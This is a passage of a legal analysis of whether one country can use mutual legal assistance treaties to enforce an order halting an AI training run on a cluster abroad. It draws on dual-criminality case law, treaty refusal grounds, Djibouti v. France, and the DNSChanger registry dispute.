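The court read the wording to mean that the two offences need not match exactly in their elements or names. The authority in the receiving state must ask whether the facts recorded in the foreign judgment would be subject to a criminal penalty if they had occurred in its own territory. The court also reasoned from the context that dual criminality must be interpreted narrowly, because it is an exception to the rule that EU states recognise each other's judgments.

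The most important passage for stop orders deals with the interest that the offence protects. The Slovak court had to suppose that the offence had taken place in Slovakia and ask whether Grundza would then have harmed a similar interest protected by Slovak law, not whether he had harmed the Czech Republic's interest in having its decisions obeyed. Under this test, the municipality's ban was therefore treated as a Slovak one, which it was a crime to break.

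The law's stated purpose also supported this result. The law aims to help prisoners return to society by letting them serve their sentences in their home countries, and a broad reading of dual criminality would have obstructed this. Falkiewicz suspects that governments mainly wanted fewer foreigners in western European prisons, but agrees with the result.

### Whether *Grundza* extends to a foreign AI order

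*Grundza* binds only EU members, though a court in Japan, Canada or the United Arab Emirates could cite it as a persuasive example. It interprets a law on transferring sentences. Requests for evidence within the EU come under a different law, the European Investigation Order directive, which does not contain the words "whatever its constituent elements or however it is described", on which the Court of Justice relied.

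Falkiewicz argues that the same approach should still apply to evidence. Lack of dual criminality is an exception to a duty to cooperate for evidence too, and states have traditionally applied the condition less strictly to evidence than to extradition. It would be odd to transpose the facts when deciding whether to extradite someone but not when deciding whether to hand over bank records.

The Court of Justice has since applied a similar test to arrest warrants, which strengthens this argument. In *KL* (C-168/21, 2022), Italy wanted France to surrender a man convicted in Italy of "devastation and looting" during the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa. A breach of the peace was an element of the Italian offence but not of any French one. Wahl explains in *CJEU Gives Guidance on Double Criminality Test* that the court required only that the acts be criminal in France, even if the French offence did not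 protect public peace. The man faced more than twelve years in an Italian prison, so the generous test can no longer depend on whether it helps the prisoner. Bondi (2024), in *Double criminality and the European Arrest Warrant*, criticises the judgment for weakening the protection of dual criminality and warns of the consequences for human rights.

Under *KL*, the purposes of the two offences need not match, so B could not object that its offence of disobeying officials has nothing to do with AI safety. A's prosecutors could also argue that every state has an interest in having its lawful orders obeyed, and that the company harmed that interest. If official orders could never be transposed, no state could get help with this class of offence, however serious the order. B would also only be gathering evidence that the company had disobeyed A's order, not enforcing the order.

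I find the case against extension stronger where B has no comparable power over AI. Slovakia and the Czech Republic both ban people from driving, so it was easy to imagine a Slovak authority in place of the Czech one. B's court could do the same for a stop order only by inventing a regulatory power that B's legislature has never granted and may have deliberately rejected. The approach would also cover orders that it shouldn't. A government could order a newspaper to stop publishing, make disobedience a crime, and then ask for help from any country with a general offence of disobeying officials. B would have other reasons to refuse that request, but it could no longer refuse for lack of dual criminality.

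The argument that exceptions must be narrow is also much weaker outside the EU. It depends on the principle that member states recognise each other's judicial decisions, which relies on shared courts and a shared charter of rights. An ordinary MLAT is not based on that principle, so there is no particular reason to interpret its conditions in A's favour.

Finally, the cluster's location complicates the comparison. Grundza broke a Czech ban in the Czech Republic, so the Slovak court only had to imagine a Slovak ban broken in Slovakia. A's order concerns machines in another country. An exact equivalent would be an agency in B ordering a company to stop machines in A, and B's court would have to ask whether B punishes defiance that takes place abroad. Britain's Extradition Act 2003 requires a comparison of this kind for some offences committed outside the requesting state. If B's offence applies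 only within its borders, A's request may fail even if B has a very similar statute, unless A can again show that the disobedience took place at headquarters.

### The Santa Fe requests

The best-known dispute over dual criminality between a regulator and a foreign government arose from Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's takeover of Santa Fe International Corporation in 1981. Santa Fe held confidential talks about the sale from June to early October. In the last days before the announcement on 5 October, unknown buyers acting through Swiss banks bought 35,000 Santa Fe shares and options on another 300,000. The announcement raised the value of these holdings by more than $5 million, and the buyers sold most of them.

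The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspected insider trading, but Swiss bank secrecy kept it from identifying the buyers. On 22 March 1982 the Justice Department asked Switzerland for bank documents and testimony under the 1973 treaty. The Swiss Federal Office of Police agreed within two weeks. Swiss law had no specific offence of insider trading, but the office considered that the trades would amount to fraud and a breach of commercial secrecy. One of the buyers objected, lost, and appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court.

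The court ruled in his favour on 26 January 1983 (Poncet, 1983), but it rejected his argument that an SEC investigation was not a criminal matter. The investigation fell within the treaty because the SEC could still refer the case to prosecutors, and American law punished wilful insider trading with up to five years in prison. The request failed because the United States wanted compulsory measures, which required the conduct to be a crime in Switzerland too.

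The Swiss Federal Supreme Court compared the trades with three Swiss offences:

- Disloyal management required harm to the financial interests that the offender was supposed to protect. Neither Santa Fe nor Kuwait Petroleum had lost money.
- Fraud required the offender to deceive somebody cunningly, or to exploit an existing mistake by actively reinforcing it. Buyers and sellers on a stock exchange never meet, and the sellers would have sold at the market price to someone else anyway.
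- Breach of commercial secrecy covered a person who revealed a secret that they had a duty to keep, and a person who profited from the revelation. It did not cover an insider who kept the secret and traded on it alone.

Under the third offence, a director who bought shares in his own company before a merger committed no crime, but a friend who bought shares on his tip did. The American authorities did not state in their request which had happened. Because the conduct might have been lawful in Switzerland, the court would not order banks to break secrecy, and it annulled the decision to help.

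On fraud, the police office had argued that the buyers' silence was deceptive because American law obliged them either to tell the sellers about the merger or not to trade. The court refused to use a duty from American law to establish a Swiss offence, and found that Swiss law imposed no such duty on insiders. A stop order also imposes a duty under foreign law, so B could cite this reasoning against A.

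A would reply that an order addressed to one company is more like Grundza's driving ban than like a general rule for stock markets, so the order is one of the facts of the case, which a court can transpose. B could answer that the order has legal force only because of a general rule in A's statute, and that B has no such rule. Neither judgment settles the point. I think a court outside the EU would be more likely to follow the Swiss reasoning, because it preserves the requested state's own choices about regulation.

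The United States made a new request that addressed the missing fact and described the buyers as people who had received the secret from insiders. The court had meanwhile held, in two related cases, that this kind of secrecy offence was not on the treaty's list, so compulsory measures depended on the separate provision for serious offences. On 16 May 1984 it allowed the assistance. Zagaris (1987), in *Swiss Lower House Approves Insider Trading Bill*, notes that this was the first time it had upheld a decision to help the United States in an insider trading case. The ruling also seemed to let a state renew a failed request whenever it had new findings. In notes to the Swiss Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Opinion in the Second Santa Fe Case Concerning Judicial Assistance* (1985), the translator wondered whether the judges meant to allow this indefinitely.

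A's prosecutors should therefore read B's criminal code before they write their request, so that they can include the facts that matter under B's law. If the AI system has broken into other computers, for instance, they should mention it, because unauthorised access is a crime in most countries. The offence usually requires intent, though, and a company that lost control of its system may not have intended the break-in. Continuing to run the system after learning of the break-in would be better evidence of intent. Even a successful request would concern the hacking rather than the stop order. If the company has only continued a training run that is lawful in B, rewording the request will not help.

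### The change in Swiss law

After the second ruling, an insider who traded alone still committed no crime in Switzerland. The two governments had agreed in August 1982 on a temporary arrangement for obtaining information from Swiss banks, but the lasting solution was to change Swiss law. The Swiss parliament adopted an insider trading bill in December 1987, and the new offence took effect on 1 July 1988.

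An early test involved the French company Pechiney's purchase of the American company Triangle Industries, announced in November 1988. The SEC again asked Switzerland for information about suspicious trades. Pechiney's American subsidiary challenged the decision to help, and the Swiss Supreme Court dismissed its appeal (Niedermeier 1990, *Swiss Supreme Court Rules On Judicial Assistance Request In Insider Trading Case*).

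A government that wants help with AI stop orders might try to get B to make a similar change. It shouldn't expect this to be quick, since more than six years passed between the first Santa Fe request and the new Swiss offence. Switzerland also had strong reasons to cooperate. Its banks depended on access to American markets, and American courts had begun to threaten them with daily fines for withholding customers' names. A ban on insider trading did little harm to the Swiss economy, but a country that has attracted large AI clusters by regulating them lightly would have much more to lose from changing its law.

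B could meet this requirement without copying A's statute. If B gave one of its own agencies the power to stop dangerous training runs and made it a crime to defy that agency's orders, B's courts could imagine that the agency had issued A's order, without having to invent a power that B's law lacks. The two countries' powers would still have to overlap in the case at hand. For example, if B's agency could act only after a system had caused deaths, an order to halt a training run as a precaution would have no counterpart in B.

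## Grounds for refusing, and countries with no treaty

Suppose State B passes a law much like State A's, so that the company's defiance would be a crime in both countries. B may still refuse to help on the grounds listed in its mutual legal assistance treaty with A. American treaties generally don't require refusal on these grounds, so B's central authority may decide to help even when one applies.

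The agreement between the United States and China, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2000), contains nearly all the usual grounds for refusing a request. The American treaty with Malaysia has a similar list, which the State Department explained to senators in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Malaysia on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2006). Apart from dual criminality and essential interests, most of these grounds are a poor fit for a stop order. The essential interests clause is broad enough to cover almost any request about a large cluster.

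### Political and military offences

A state may refuse a request that relates to a political offence. The classic examples are crimes against the state, such as treason and sedition, and some countries also include ordinary crimes committed in a political struggle. Neither category covers a company that keeps training a model in order to sell it.

The US–China agreement also lets a country refuse requests that are "politically motivated", or that are made to punish somebody for their race, religion, nationality or political opinions. B could plausibly refuse on these grounds if A had issued stop orders only against companies from B, or only against competitors of A's own leading developer. A would need to show that it had acted on a real incident and that it treats its own companies the same way.

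The exception for military offences covers only misconduct that is not a civilian crime, such as desertion. A company that defies a regulator has not committed a military offence, even if it is training the model for B's army. However, the army's involvement would matter a great deal under the essential interests clause.

### Double jeopardy and domestic investigations

Under the treaty with Malaysia, the requested state may refuse if one of its own courts has already convicted or acquitted the person of the same offence. The US–China text refers more loosely to a "final decision" on the same suspect, which might include a prosecutor's decision to close a case.

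If training is lawful in B, B will have tried nobody for it. But if B has its own offence, B could protect the company by prosecuting it first and accepting a small fine. A could reply that defiance is a continuing offence, and that a conviction for March does not cover training that continues in April. That reply is stronger if A's statute makes each day a separate offence.

B may also postpone its help if the request would interfere with a criminal case of its own. This could easily happen after a serious AI incident, because B's police might be investigating the same break-in or the same deaths. Under the US–China agreement, B would have to give reasons for the delay and answer reasonable questions about progress, but the agreement sets no time limit. If a training run will finish in six weeks, a two-month postponement has the same effect as a refusal. The treaty with Malaysia requires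 the domestic matter to be criminal, so a review by B's AI regulator would not justify a postponement.

The treaty with Malaysia also allows either country to refuse requests over offences of "insufficient gravity", which might include defying a stop order. The negotiators expected the two countries to use this ground rarely, if ever. It would be easier to invoke if the penalty for defiance were only a modest fine.

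### Essential interests

The US–China agreement allows a state to refuse a request if carrying it out would prejudice its "sovereignty, security, public order (ordre publique), important public policy or other essential interests". The narrowest clauses in the nineteen American treaties that the Senate considered in 1998 mentioned only security "or similar essential interests". The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations expected these differences to restrain states little, because once states had accepted a reason under one clause, other states would claim it under theirs.

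The committee's main example was the death penalty. Countries that had abolished it had used the clause to refuse help in American capital cases, and the committee thought others might insist on a promise that prosecutors would not seek a death sentence. Its second example is much closer to an AI stop order. A country might refuse an American request about conduct on its own territory if it considered the American claim of jurisdiction "extraterritorial and objectionable". An order from A to switch off machines in B that B has chosen to let run would be a very clear case of such a claim.

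Under the clause, B could object on sovereignty grounds that A is trying to regulate B's industry. It could object on security grounds if its armed forces or intelligence services use the cluster, or expect to use the model. It could also argue that the cluster is central to its economic policy, because B has committed land, electricity and public money to it.

The economic argument is weakest under a clause limited to security and "similar" interests, since lost revenue is not much like a threat to security. It is much stronger under the US–China wording, because a national plan to lead in AI could count as important public policy. Within the EU, B could not refuse in order to defend an industry, because the relevant ground in the European Investigation Order directive covers only essential national security interests and the protection of sources and classified intelligence.

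A's best reply is that the clause covers harm from carrying out the request, not harm from A's original order. If A asks for three months of electricity bills, B loses very little by sending them, even if it objects to the order. Server logs are more sensitive, especially if other customers share the cluster. The model's weights may be the company's most valuable property, and B might regard them as a strategic asset. If A wants B's police to seize the servers, carrying out the request would itself stop the run, so all three of B's arguments would apply in full.

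The clause also doesn't provide for weighing B's interests against A's, so B may refuse however dangerous A believes the system to be and however strong A's evidence is. But B doesn't have to refuse, and the evidence could still persuade it to help, since a system out of control in B's territory may threaten B first.

The United States could be in B's position. The committee expected it to use the clause when a foreign investigation concerned conduct that the US Constitution protects. If another government ordered an American company to shut down a model because of the political opinions it produced, the Justice Department would very probably refuse to help on free speech grounds. Refusing on those grounds would be harder if the order followed a cyberattack.

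### Who decides, and what B still owes A

Under most American treaties, the central authority decides whether to invoke a ground for refusal. National law may give that decision to someone else, such as a judge. A should find out early who decides, because an encouraging letter from B's justice ministry means little if someone else makes the final decision.

Neither A nor the company can usually use the treaty to challenge the decision in court. American treaties give private persons no right to impede a request, although the company may still have remedies under B's own law, as the share buyer in the first Santa Fe case did. A's remedy is to complain to B. Under the US–China agreement, which provides for no court or arbitrator, the central authorities try to settle disputes about its meaning, and diplomats take over if they fail.

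Under both the Chinese and Malaysian texts, B's central authority must consult A's before refusing, to see whether B could help subject to conditions. If A accepts the conditions, A must comply with them. If B still refuses, it must give reasons.

These duties can be useful. The Senate committee described the power to refuse as a power to reshape requests too, and a request about a cluster has many parts that B could separate. B might let A's prosecutors question the data centre's manager but not search the building. It might supply power records but withhold anything that reveals the model's design, or let an expert inspect the logs without copying them. The death penalty cases suggest that A could also make promises, such as not to use the evidence to seek confiscation of the hardware. Such a bargain could help A prove its case, but it would leave the machines running.

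### *Djibouti v. France*

The leading international judgment on these clauses arose from the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who was advising the country's justice ministry. Both countries opened investigations. On 3 November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its investigation file under a mutual assistance convention the two had signed in 1986.

France seemed willing at first. On 27 January 2005 a senior aide to the French justice minister wrote that he had asked for a copy of the file to reach Djibouti by the end of February. But on 8 February the investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused to send it. She considered that doing so would be contrary to France's essential interests, because the file contained declassified defence documents as well as information and witness statements from another case. In June the French ambassador told Djibouti of the refusal without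 explaining it.

No treaty gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over Djibouti's case against France, so Djibouti could sue only if France agreed. Djibouti filed its application in January 2006 and invited France to consent, which France did that summer. According to the court's judgment in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), this was the first time it had decided the merits of a case brought in this way. A should not count on B to consent. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general.

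The court ruled on 4 June 2008, and on nearly every point it favoured the state that had refused:

- The duty to carry out a request obliged France to start the procedure in its own law. It did not guarantee that Djibouti would get the file.
- The aide's letter was not a binding promise, and under French law he could not have made one, because only an investigating judge could carry out the request.
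- Djibouti could not demand help on the ground that it had helped France before. Each request had to be assessed separately.
- A 1977 treaty of friendship between the two countries did not prevent France from using an exception in the 1986 convention.

The convention allowed a state to refuse if it "considers" that a request is likely to harm its essential interests. The court accepted that this wording gave France very considerable discretion, but held that France had to exercise it in good faith. It therefore asked whether the judge's reasons fell within the clause, and found that they did. It did not ask whether the documents would have damaged French security, or whether that damage outweighed Djibouti's need for them.

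The court came closest to a stricter review when it considered whether France could have given partial help. Clément's decision did not explain why France couldn't send the file with the sensitive pages removed. The court generously took an explanation from France's arguments during the case, which indicated that intelligence material appeared throughout the file. A could still use the passage to press B to explain why it can't provide, say, the billing records of a cluster that also does military work, since those are much easier to separate from secrets.

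France committed one breach, because Article 17 of the convention required reasons for any refusal and the ambassador's letter contained none. France claimed to have sent an earlier letter citing the essential interests clause, but could not prove it. The court added that citing the clause would not have been enough without a brief further explanation, partly because an explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith. The requesting state learned the reasons many months later, during the lawsuit, but this did not cure the breach.

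The breach did not invalidate the refusal, because the duty to give reasons was separate from the right to refuse. The court treated its finding of a violation as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to hand over anything, so Djibouti had waited three years and seven months without getting the file. The court also rejected all of Djibouti's other claims, including those about French summonses to its president.

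A government that refuses to help with a stop order could comply with this judgment by writing a short paragraph, which might explain that its defence ministry relies on the cluster and that the records would reveal how. If that were true, A would be unlikely to overturn the refusal, even before a court with jurisdiction. The judgment would help A more if B's reasons were obviously false or unrelated to any interest that the clause protects.

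### Why states want a broad right to refuse

Governments accept a general duty to help foreign prosecutors partly because they know they can refuse in the cases that worry them most. In his letter sending the EU–US agreement to the Senate, President George W. Bush pointed out that each side kept its right to refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The Senate relied on the same right in 1998, when it approved the nineteen treaties on the condition that the United States refuse help if it had specific information that a senior foreign official who would see the evidence was involved in a serious crime. Without this right, some of these treaties might not exist, and A would then have no enforceable claim even to routine bank records.

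A state is more likely to invoke the clause when the AI cluster is more important. B would probably help act against a small company running a fraudulent chatbot on rented servers, but it would be far less likely to help stop the most capable model in the country, which may be the one A has most reason to fear.

Narrowing the clause in advance is more realistic than removing it, since without the clause a state that considers a cluster vital would probably still refuse, or withdraw from the treaty. The treaty with Malaysia already forbids refusal solely because of bank secrecy or because the offence concerns taxes. Its annex lists offences for which neither side can claim a lack of dual criminality, and the two governments can change the list by exchanging notes, without amending the treaty. A and B could similarly agree not to refuse a request about a listed kind of AI incident merely because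 the cluster is commercially valuable. They would have to agree before an incident, while neither knows whether it will be the one asking. B would surely keep its exception for national security, so the agreement would help least with military systems.

### Countries with no treaty

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties of the United States* (2022) lists the American treaties and the date each took effect. The table draws on that list for some of the places that host large AI clusters or are trying to attract them, and adds later developments for the United Arab Emirates.

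| Location of the cluster | Is an agreement with the United States in force? |
|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, since 1990 |
| United Kingdom | Yes, since 1996 |
| South Korea | Yes, since 1997 |
| France | Yes, since 2001 |
| China | Yes, since 2001, as an executive agreement rather than a treaty |
| India | Yes, since 2005 |
| Japan | Yes, since 2006 |
| Malaysia | Yes, since 2009 |
| Singapore | For drug crimes only |
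| Hong Kong | Suspended |
| United Arab Emirates | No, signed in 2022 but awaiting Senate approval |
| Saudi Arabia | No |
| Norway | No |

The gaps in the Gulf matter most, because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia both plan some of the largest clusters outside the United States and China. American and Emirati officials signed their treaty in Abu Dhabi on 24 February 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and United Arab Emirates Sign Bilateral Agreement* called it the first such agreement in the Arabian Peninsula. President Biden did not send it to the Senate until 14 January 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with the United Arab Emirates on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2025). In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page showed no action since then.

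Other countries have different treaty gaps. Britain's *Treaty List August 2026* (2026) includes a general mutual legal assistance treaty with the Emirates, but only a more limited one with Saudi Arabia. Britain could therefore use a treaty to ask Abu Dhabi for help with a stop order backed by criminal law, which the United States could not.

Without a treaty, A can send a letter rogatory, rely on a multilateral convention if one covers the crime, or ask B to use its domestic law. Many countries have a statute for such requests. *International Cooperation*, a paper published by a UN crime-prevention institute in Japan, explains that Malaysia's minister responsible for legal affairs may issue a "special direction" to let the authorities act for a state that has no treaty, if the attorney general recommends it and the request meets the statute's other requirements. The UAE's money-laundering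 law of October 2025 is narrower. It allows the authorities to enforce foreign confiscation judgments without a treaty, according to the UAE Embassy's *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing*, but it does not help a foreign state obtain server logs.

Where no treaty applies, B has no duty to help A and may refuse without consulting A or giving a reason. It may also ask for a promise of similar help in return. A treaty matters less for a request to seize a nationally important cluster, which B could refuse either way, than for ordinary evidence such as invoices and witness statements. B has no good ground for refusing to provide such evidence, so a treaty would oblige it to do so.

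### China's 2018 law

China has an agreement with the United States, but it also controls what people in China may do for foreign prosecutors. Its Law on International Criminal Judicial Assistance took effect on 26 October 2018. Under Article 4, no institution, organisation or individual in China may give a foreign country evidence or other assistance covered by the law unless the competent Chinese authorities consent. Foreign authorities also need consent to carry out their own criminal procedures there. Article 20, as translated in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018), requires a Chinese agency that wants a foreign state to serve documents to first get approval from the authority above it.

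A can still send a request under a treaty, but the law blocks informal ways of getting the evidence. Suppose the company has its headquarters in A and its cluster in China, and A's prosecutors ask the headquarters for the cluster's logs. An engineer in China who sends them for use in the criminal case without official approval breaks Chinese law, even if the company is willing to cooperate. Approval may take a long time or never come, and the officials deciding whether to grant it can consider China's sovereignty, security and public interest.

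It is less clear that the 2018 law would stop the company from obeying A's order. The law covers assistance in criminal cases, such as serving documents, taking evidence and freezing property. A company that shuts down its own training run on instructions from headquarters is not obviously doing any of these. Proving the shutdown to A could be harder. If A has only a regulatory order, the 2018 law probably does not apply to the proof, but China's Data Security Law of 2021 may. It forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. A regulator that enforces a stop order could well count as a law enforcement body.

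Courts elsewhere do not always accept such laws as an excuse. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt findings and fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records from an American investigation into North Korean finance. The banks had argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the agreement between the two governments. A company with offices in both A and China could face the same choice over its logs, and A's courts could pressure it without China's help. They would have much less influence over a Chinese company with no business or property in A.

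## Whether a request can produce an order to stop

Suppose State A asks State B to order the company to halt the training run. State B wants to help and has an offence that matches State A's. Its prosecutors still need a power in State B's own law to give the order, and in most countries they would struggle to find one.

### What criminal powers can do

As with any request, B would use the powers its own law provides for criminal cases. These allow the authorities to find, copy, remove or hold things. Most such measures finish quickly. A search ends when the officers leave the building, and a demand for records ends when the company hands them over.

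Somebody has to supervise an injunction for as long as it is in force. If the injunction halted a training run, B's court would have to decide whether the company may save the weights, run small tests on them, or continue the run on another cluster. Someone with technical knowledge would then have to keep checking the machines. Regulators and civil courts do this sort of work, but prosecutors gathering evidence for a foreign trial rarely do.

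The United States would have the same difficulty if it were State B. A 2009 federal statute lets a judge issue the orders needed to carry out a foreign request in a criminal case. The orders it lists are search warrants, orders for communications data, and orders to testify or produce documents. A judge could treat the list as incomplete, but an order to halt training would be unlike anything on it.

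Some countries let criminal courts restrict a business before any conviction. In France, an investigating judge can bar a company under formal investigation from certain activities if there is reason to fear a new offence. In England, the High Court can impose a serious crime prevention order on a company, even for an offence committed abroad, if the conduct would also be a serious offence in England. But the French power requires a French investigation of the company, and the English one requires an application by a British authority. A can send its evidence and suggest that B start its own case, but an MLAT does not normally oblige B to do so.

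A would not get much further by first obtaining an injunction from its own court. Apart from orders to confiscate property, mutual legal assistance is not a general way to enforce foreign court orders. The 1959 European Convention, as amended by the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the European Convention on Mutual Assistance* (2001), expressly excludes the enforcement of verdicts. (The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.)

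### The catch-all clause

A's lawyers would probably turn next to the clause in many American treaties that covers any other assistance B's law does not prohibit. They could argue that the treaty covers an order to halt a training run if no law in B forbids such an order.

The best precedent is testimony by video link, which the older treaties between the United States and EU members generally did not mention. According to the Council of the European Union handbook, some of those countries nevertheless provided it under the catch-all clause, where they had the technology and their law was compatible with it. So the clause can cover help that the negotiators did not list and may not have imagined.

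Other EU members did not think their treaties covered video testimony, and the United States could not get it from them until the 2003 agreement added an article on it. Video testimony also required little new law in the requested state, because its courts could already summon witnesses and question them in a courtroom. The link only changed how people in the United States heard the answers. A request to stop a training run is different because B's criminal courts usually have no existing power to stop the company.

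The words "not prohibited" are also narrower than they seem. A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but most legal systems require officials who restrict somebody's rights to have a law that authorises the act. The Dutch code of criminal procedure, for example, begins by allowing criminal proceedings only in the manner that the law provides. If B has such a rule, a halt that no statute authorises is prohibited, so the clause does not cover it.

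A could reply that the treaty itself is the authorisation. In its discussion of joint investigation teams, the Council of the European Union handbook acknowledges that a state may sometimes be able to take a measure only because a treaty "bestows" the power. Many American treaties also authorise the requested state's courts to issue subpoenas, search warrants or other orders necessary to execute a request. Where courts apply treaties directly, A could cite this provision together with the catch-all clause to ask a judge for one of those "other orders".

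The argument is respectable but would probably fail. A judge would likely read "other orders" in light of the subpoenas and warrants mentioned beside them. In Europe, the company could also rely on human rights law, which requires any restriction of its property rights to have a legal basis clear enough for it to foresee the consequences. A promise of unspecified further help is unlikely to meet that standard.

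States that want a new form of assistance usually write it into a treaty. The Second Additional Protocol has an article on video hearings, which requires a state to agree to one if it has the equipment and the hearing would not violate fundamental principles of its law. A state may not refuse merely because its law does not provide for such hearings, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol to the European Convention* (2001). The Council has since prepared a third protocol, partly because videoconferencing has become more common, according to one of its draft reports. A and B could likewise agree on an article about halting AI systems, and B could pass a law letting its courts apply it.

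### Provisional measures under the European protocol

If A and B are both parties to the Second Additional Protocol, Article 24 gives A a more promising basis for its request. It allows the requested state to act provisionally to preserve evidence, to maintain "an existing situation" or to protect "endangered legal interests". Only the first purpose is expressly about evidence.

The phrase about an existing situation suits A badly because the machines in the data centre are already running, so an order to maintain that situation would let the training continue. A could argue that the situation to maintain is the model's unfinished state, but this is rather strained. The phrase about endangered legal interests is a better basis, since the safety of the public or of computer networks could count as such an interest. It is wide enough to cover a temporary halt if B's law allows one.

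The main obstacle is the condition that B act "in accordance with its national law". Article 24 says that B "may" act on those terms, which creates neither a duty nor a new power. The Council of Europe explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, treats the fact that a state took a measure as a sign that the measure met the requirements of that state's law. It links the article to investigations, whose success often depends on how quickly the other state acts, and gives no example of a measure that would stop a business. States cannot make reservations to Article 24, but they have little need to, because they can decline any request made under it.

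A might also cite Article 8, which obliges B to follow "formalities or procedures" that A's law requires, even unfamiliar ones, unless they are contrary to fundamental principles of B's law. According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted states to do what the other state asked for instead of something equivalent. The report's examples are warnings to suspects about their rights, the presence of defence counsel, and cross-examination. These all concern how B questions people, and none would help A stop a cluster.

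The domestic law behind Article 24 might look like Switzerland's. Article 18 of its 1981 statute on international mutual assistance lets Swiss authorities order provisional measures for almost the same purposes as those listed in the protocol. The federal justice office may act as soon as a foreign state announces a request, before the request arrives, if delay would be dangerous and there is enough information to judge whether the conditions are met. An appeal does not suspend the measure.

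If the cluster were in Switzerland, A would have a serious argument. But Swiss authorities mainly use Article 18 to block bank accounts and secure evidence, and there is no well-known case of a state using either provision to halt a company's operations. A Swiss court would also ask whether the measure was proportionate and whether the foreign proceedings justified it. If A wanted the halt only to prevent harm, rather than to support a prosecution, the court might well decide that this went beyond mutual assistance.

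Article 24 has two practical advantages. B can grant a request in part or for a limited time, so A could ask for a two-week pause while it sends its evidence. B may accept that more readily than an open-ended ban. A regulator can also use the article if its case meets the European test for administrative offences, and under the Council of Europe protocol it can usually send the request directly.

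### The DNSChanger request

The nearest precedent for a request to restrict how an organisation uses its own computer systems comes from the Netherlands. In autumn 2011, the FBI, NASA's inspector general and the Estonian police broke up a criminal group operating from Estonia. According to the Hague district court's judgment (Rechtbank Den Haag, *Vonnis*, 2013), the group was accused of infecting at least four million computers in more than a hundred countries with DNSChanger, malware that altered the settings computers use to find websites.

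When somebody types the name of their bank into a browser, the computer requests the bank's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, from a domain name server. DNSChanger sent these requests to servers run by the criminals, who could return the address of a website of their own. One estimate put their earnings at $14 million.

If the FBI had switched off the false servers, infected computers could no longer have found websites by name. On 3 November 2011, a federal judge in New York therefore put a company, Internet Systems Consortium, in charge of replacing them with servers that gave correct results at the same addresses. This would work only if the suspects could not transfer the addresses to somebody else, so the judge ordered the world's five regional internet registries, which distribute IP addresses and record who holds them, to prevent any transfer without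 permission from the FBI or the prosecutors.

One of the five, RIPE NCC, is an association in Amsterdam that serves Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. On the day of the New York order, the United States asked the Dutch authorities to have it carried out. In December 2010, the United States had already sent the Netherlands a request for investigative help in the same case.

The request met the conditions that State A would find hardest to satisfy. It came from a criminal investigation, and the Dutch police considered the conduct a crime in the Netherlands too. Their order, transcribed in *Interaction between Dutch police and RIPE NCC* (Barnes, 2011), listed the relevant articles of the criminal code, including those on hacking and money laundering. The Dutch authorities also wanted to help. On 8 November, five days after the request, a police inspector acting for the public prosecutor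 ordered RIPE NCC to follow the New York order for four blocks of addresses until 22 March 2012.

The inspector relied on Article 2 of the Police Act 1993, which describes the general task of the police. The prosecutor later acknowledged that the American order had no direct force in the Netherlands and needed an independent basis in Dutch law. RIPE NCC locked the four registrations, but within three days it told him it had doubts about the order and was seeking advice.

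The prosecutor answered on 20 December. He maintained that RIPE NCC could not, in principle, ignore the order, but said he would not seize its records or prosecute it for the time being. He reserved the right to reconsider if a change in the registrations led directly to criminal use of the addresses and an immediate threat to the Dutch legal order. RIPE NCC unlocked the registrations on 10 January 2012, after nine weeks, and the prosecutor took no action. On 2 March, RIPE NCC sued the Dutch state.

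### The registry's arguments

RIPE NCC asked the court to declare that it had not been obliged to obey the order, and to forbid prosecution or seizure over similar orders in future. In its summons, *Dagvaarding* (2012), RIPE NCC examined every power the prosecutor might have used and argued that none applied. These were one party's arguments, and the court never ruled on them, but they show in detail how a well-advised company could resist a stop order passed on by B.

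The registry, RIPE NCC, argued that Article 2 gives the police a task but no power to compel anyone. It relied on a 2008 judgment in which the Dutch Supreme Court held that the article was not a statutory basis for orders that people can be punished for disobeying. Under Article 2 the police may do certain things themselves, such as photographing people in public, and someone who obstructs them may commit an offence. RIPE NCC said it had obstructed nobody and had only declined to follow the order. The prosecutor considered the order very limited and its interference with the registry's rights very slight. The registry probably had the better argument about the power to compel, because the Supreme Court's wording is so direct.

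Seizure was the prosecutor's alternative, and the registry had several objections to it:

- Its records were data, and the Dutch Supreme Court had held that computer data are not a "good" in the legal sense, because their holder still has them after somebody else makes a copy.
- The United States had asked for a freeze, not a seizure, and only an investigating judge could have approved a seizure for a foreign state.
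- Dutch law allowed seizure to establish the truth, to show unlawful gains, or to prepare for a court to confiscate property or remove it from circulation. The Americans wanted to prevent a transfer and repair the damage done by the malware.
- Taking the servers could have disrupted internet traffic without preventing a transfer, since the registry kept backups and holders could transfer their rights without its computers.

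The argument about purpose is the most useful to a company that defies a stop order. The prosecutor had indicated that he would not examine the seized records and would return them when the order expired. RIPE NCC argued that this proved he wanted to use his power to gather evidence to freeze registrations, which he had no power to do. The company would make much the same argument if B's police seized a cluster only to keep it switched off.

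Dutch prosecutors could also order that stored data be preserved for up to 90 days. The registry replied that this power only secures a copy of the data from a given date and does not prevent later changes to the live records. In a training run, such an order might protect the existing logs and weights while the company continued training.

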